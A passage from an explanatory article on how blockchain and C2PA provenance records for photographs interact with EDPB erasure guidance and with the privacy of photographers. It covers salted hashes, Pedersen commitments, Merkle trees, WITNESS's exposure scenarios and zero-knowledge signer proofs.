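$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^9} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{29} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 10<sup>22</sup> years. If the company deletes the phone number and the salt, the entry becomes a meaningless string.

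A photograph has far too many pixels to guess from its plain hash, but anyone with an exact copy can hash that copy and find the entry. The photograph can be linked to the entry for as long as any copy exists, even if all three companies delete theirs.

The EDPB discusses several ways to store data so that a company can make it unreadable later:

| What goes on the blockchain | What the company deletes | What could go wrong |
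|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | The decryption key | Someone kept the key or later breaks the encryption |
| Plain hash | The original data | Someone guesses the data or has a copy |
| Salted hash | The data and the salt | Someone kept the salt or later breaks the hash function |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | The data and the random number | Someone kept the random number |

The EDPB's guidelines are not entirely consistent about salted hashes. One passage presents them as a suitable measure, while another advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain because deletion requests are so hard to fulfil. Neither passage treats a hash as automatically anonymous, and the EDPB regards it as personal data until the company deletes the salt.

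Commitments get the most favourable treatment, on condition that they are perfectly hiding. A well-known example is the Pedersen commitment,

$$C = g^m h^r$$

where *m* is the data written as a number, *r* is random, and *g* and *h* are public values with $h = g^x$ for an *x* that nobody knows. For any other data *m′*, there is a random number

$$r' = r + \frac{m - m'}{x}$$

that produces exactly the same *C*. (The arithmetic is modulo a large prime.) Once *r* is gone, *C* fits every possible value equally well, so no computer, however powerful, can work out which one the company chose.

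However, anyone who discovers *x* can use this equation to make the commitment fit false data, and a large quantum computer could discover *x*. The protester's privacy would still be protected, but the agency could no longer rely on an old commitment as evidence unless it had renewed the record in time.

### What erasure does to the evidence

Salts also make the ledger harder to use. In the Ethereum contract that Lüthi and colleagues designed, an outsider hashes the small picture to find its entry. With a salted hash, the outsider would first have to get the salt from one of the companies, which could refuse or claim to have deleted it for privacy reasons.

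Erasure works only if every company with a copy of the salt deletes it. The agency may want to keep its copy in case it sues the developer, and the developer may be eager to delete evidence that could be used against it. The companies should agree in advance how long to keep salts and who settles disputes.

Merkle trees limit the damage that deleting one file does to other records. If the protest picture is file 3 and the tree uses salted hashes, the companies can delete the picture and its salt but keep the hash $h_3$. The proofs for the other files still work because they need $h_3$, not the picture. But nobody can then prove that the protest picture was file 3.

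Deleting the picture's data doesn't delete the identifiers attached to the entry either. If a freelance photographer submitted the entry from a personal wallet, the wallet's address stays on the blockchain permanently and may identify the photographer. The EDPB also applies retention limits to these addresses. The photographer could avoid the problem by having the agency submit the entry under its company key.

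The ledger can help with erasure because it records who received the picture. The companies should pass on the erasure request to everyone listed before they destroy the salts. Neither step will remove what a trained model has learned from the picture. Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reports that the EDPB has also opened consultations on two related subjects, anonymisation and the scraping of personal data for generative models.

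### Records that expose photographers

Privacy law protects the photographer as well as the people in the picture. *Trustworthy by Design*, from the human rights organisation WITNESS, recounts that WITNESS launched a report in July 2026 on how governments and others could use C2PA for surveillance. The report groups the dangers into misuse of regulation, capture of the system's architecture, and badly designed products. WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) says that about thirty experts reviewed it.

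The report contains seven fictional scenarios, several of which appear in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs C2PA editing software, which by default attaches her account details to everything she exports. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the footage anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

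In another scenario, a human rights organisation signs its footage from safe countries and leaves its name off footage from dangerous ones. The manifests for both kinds of footage still identify the editing tool. A government compares the anonymous war footage with the organisation's public archive and finds the same tool signature. Few other groups in the region use that tool, so the government can work out who made the footage.

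These scenarios describe plausible ways exposure could happen, but they don't show how often it does. C2PA itself recognises one of them in its *Initial Adoption Assessment*, which warns that someone could combine C2PA data with other sources to target individuals or groups. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* adds that companies that implement the standard could override some of its privacy protections.

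A public blockchain would make the second scenario worse. A manifest repository can let the organisation remove old entries once it notices the danger, but entries on a blockchain would remain, and anyone could download years of them and search for a recurring wallet address or a pattern in their timestamps.

A blockchain can, however, be more private for people who check pictures. WITNESS warns that online validation may reveal to a server who checked which picture, from where and when. An outsider with a full copy of the blockchain can look up an entry without contacting anyone.

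*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) covers ways for photographers to hide their identities, from pseudonyms to full anonymity. One example is a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to reveal only which news agency they work for. The simplest solution is for the agency to sign the picture, but the photographer then has to trust the agency to keep their name secret, even if a government demands it.

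A zero-knowledge proof could remove some of that dependence. The agency would put its photographers' public keys in a Merkle tree and publish the root. The photographer would then prove that they know a private key matching one of those public keys, without revealing which one. If the tree had 200 keys, the signer could be any of 200 people, although the picture's style or location might narrow that down. This protects the photographer, but if the protest turned out to be staged, the regulator could not tell from the proof which of the 200 had signed the picture.

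The details in the manifest need protection too. Besides their proofs about location, Awan and Collomosse tested a proof that checks whether someone has copied a watermark from another picture. The check uses the picture's fingerprint but doesn't publish it. These proofs work with the existing C2PA standard, but they don't remove the name of the editing tool, so they wouldn't have protected the organisation in the second scenario.
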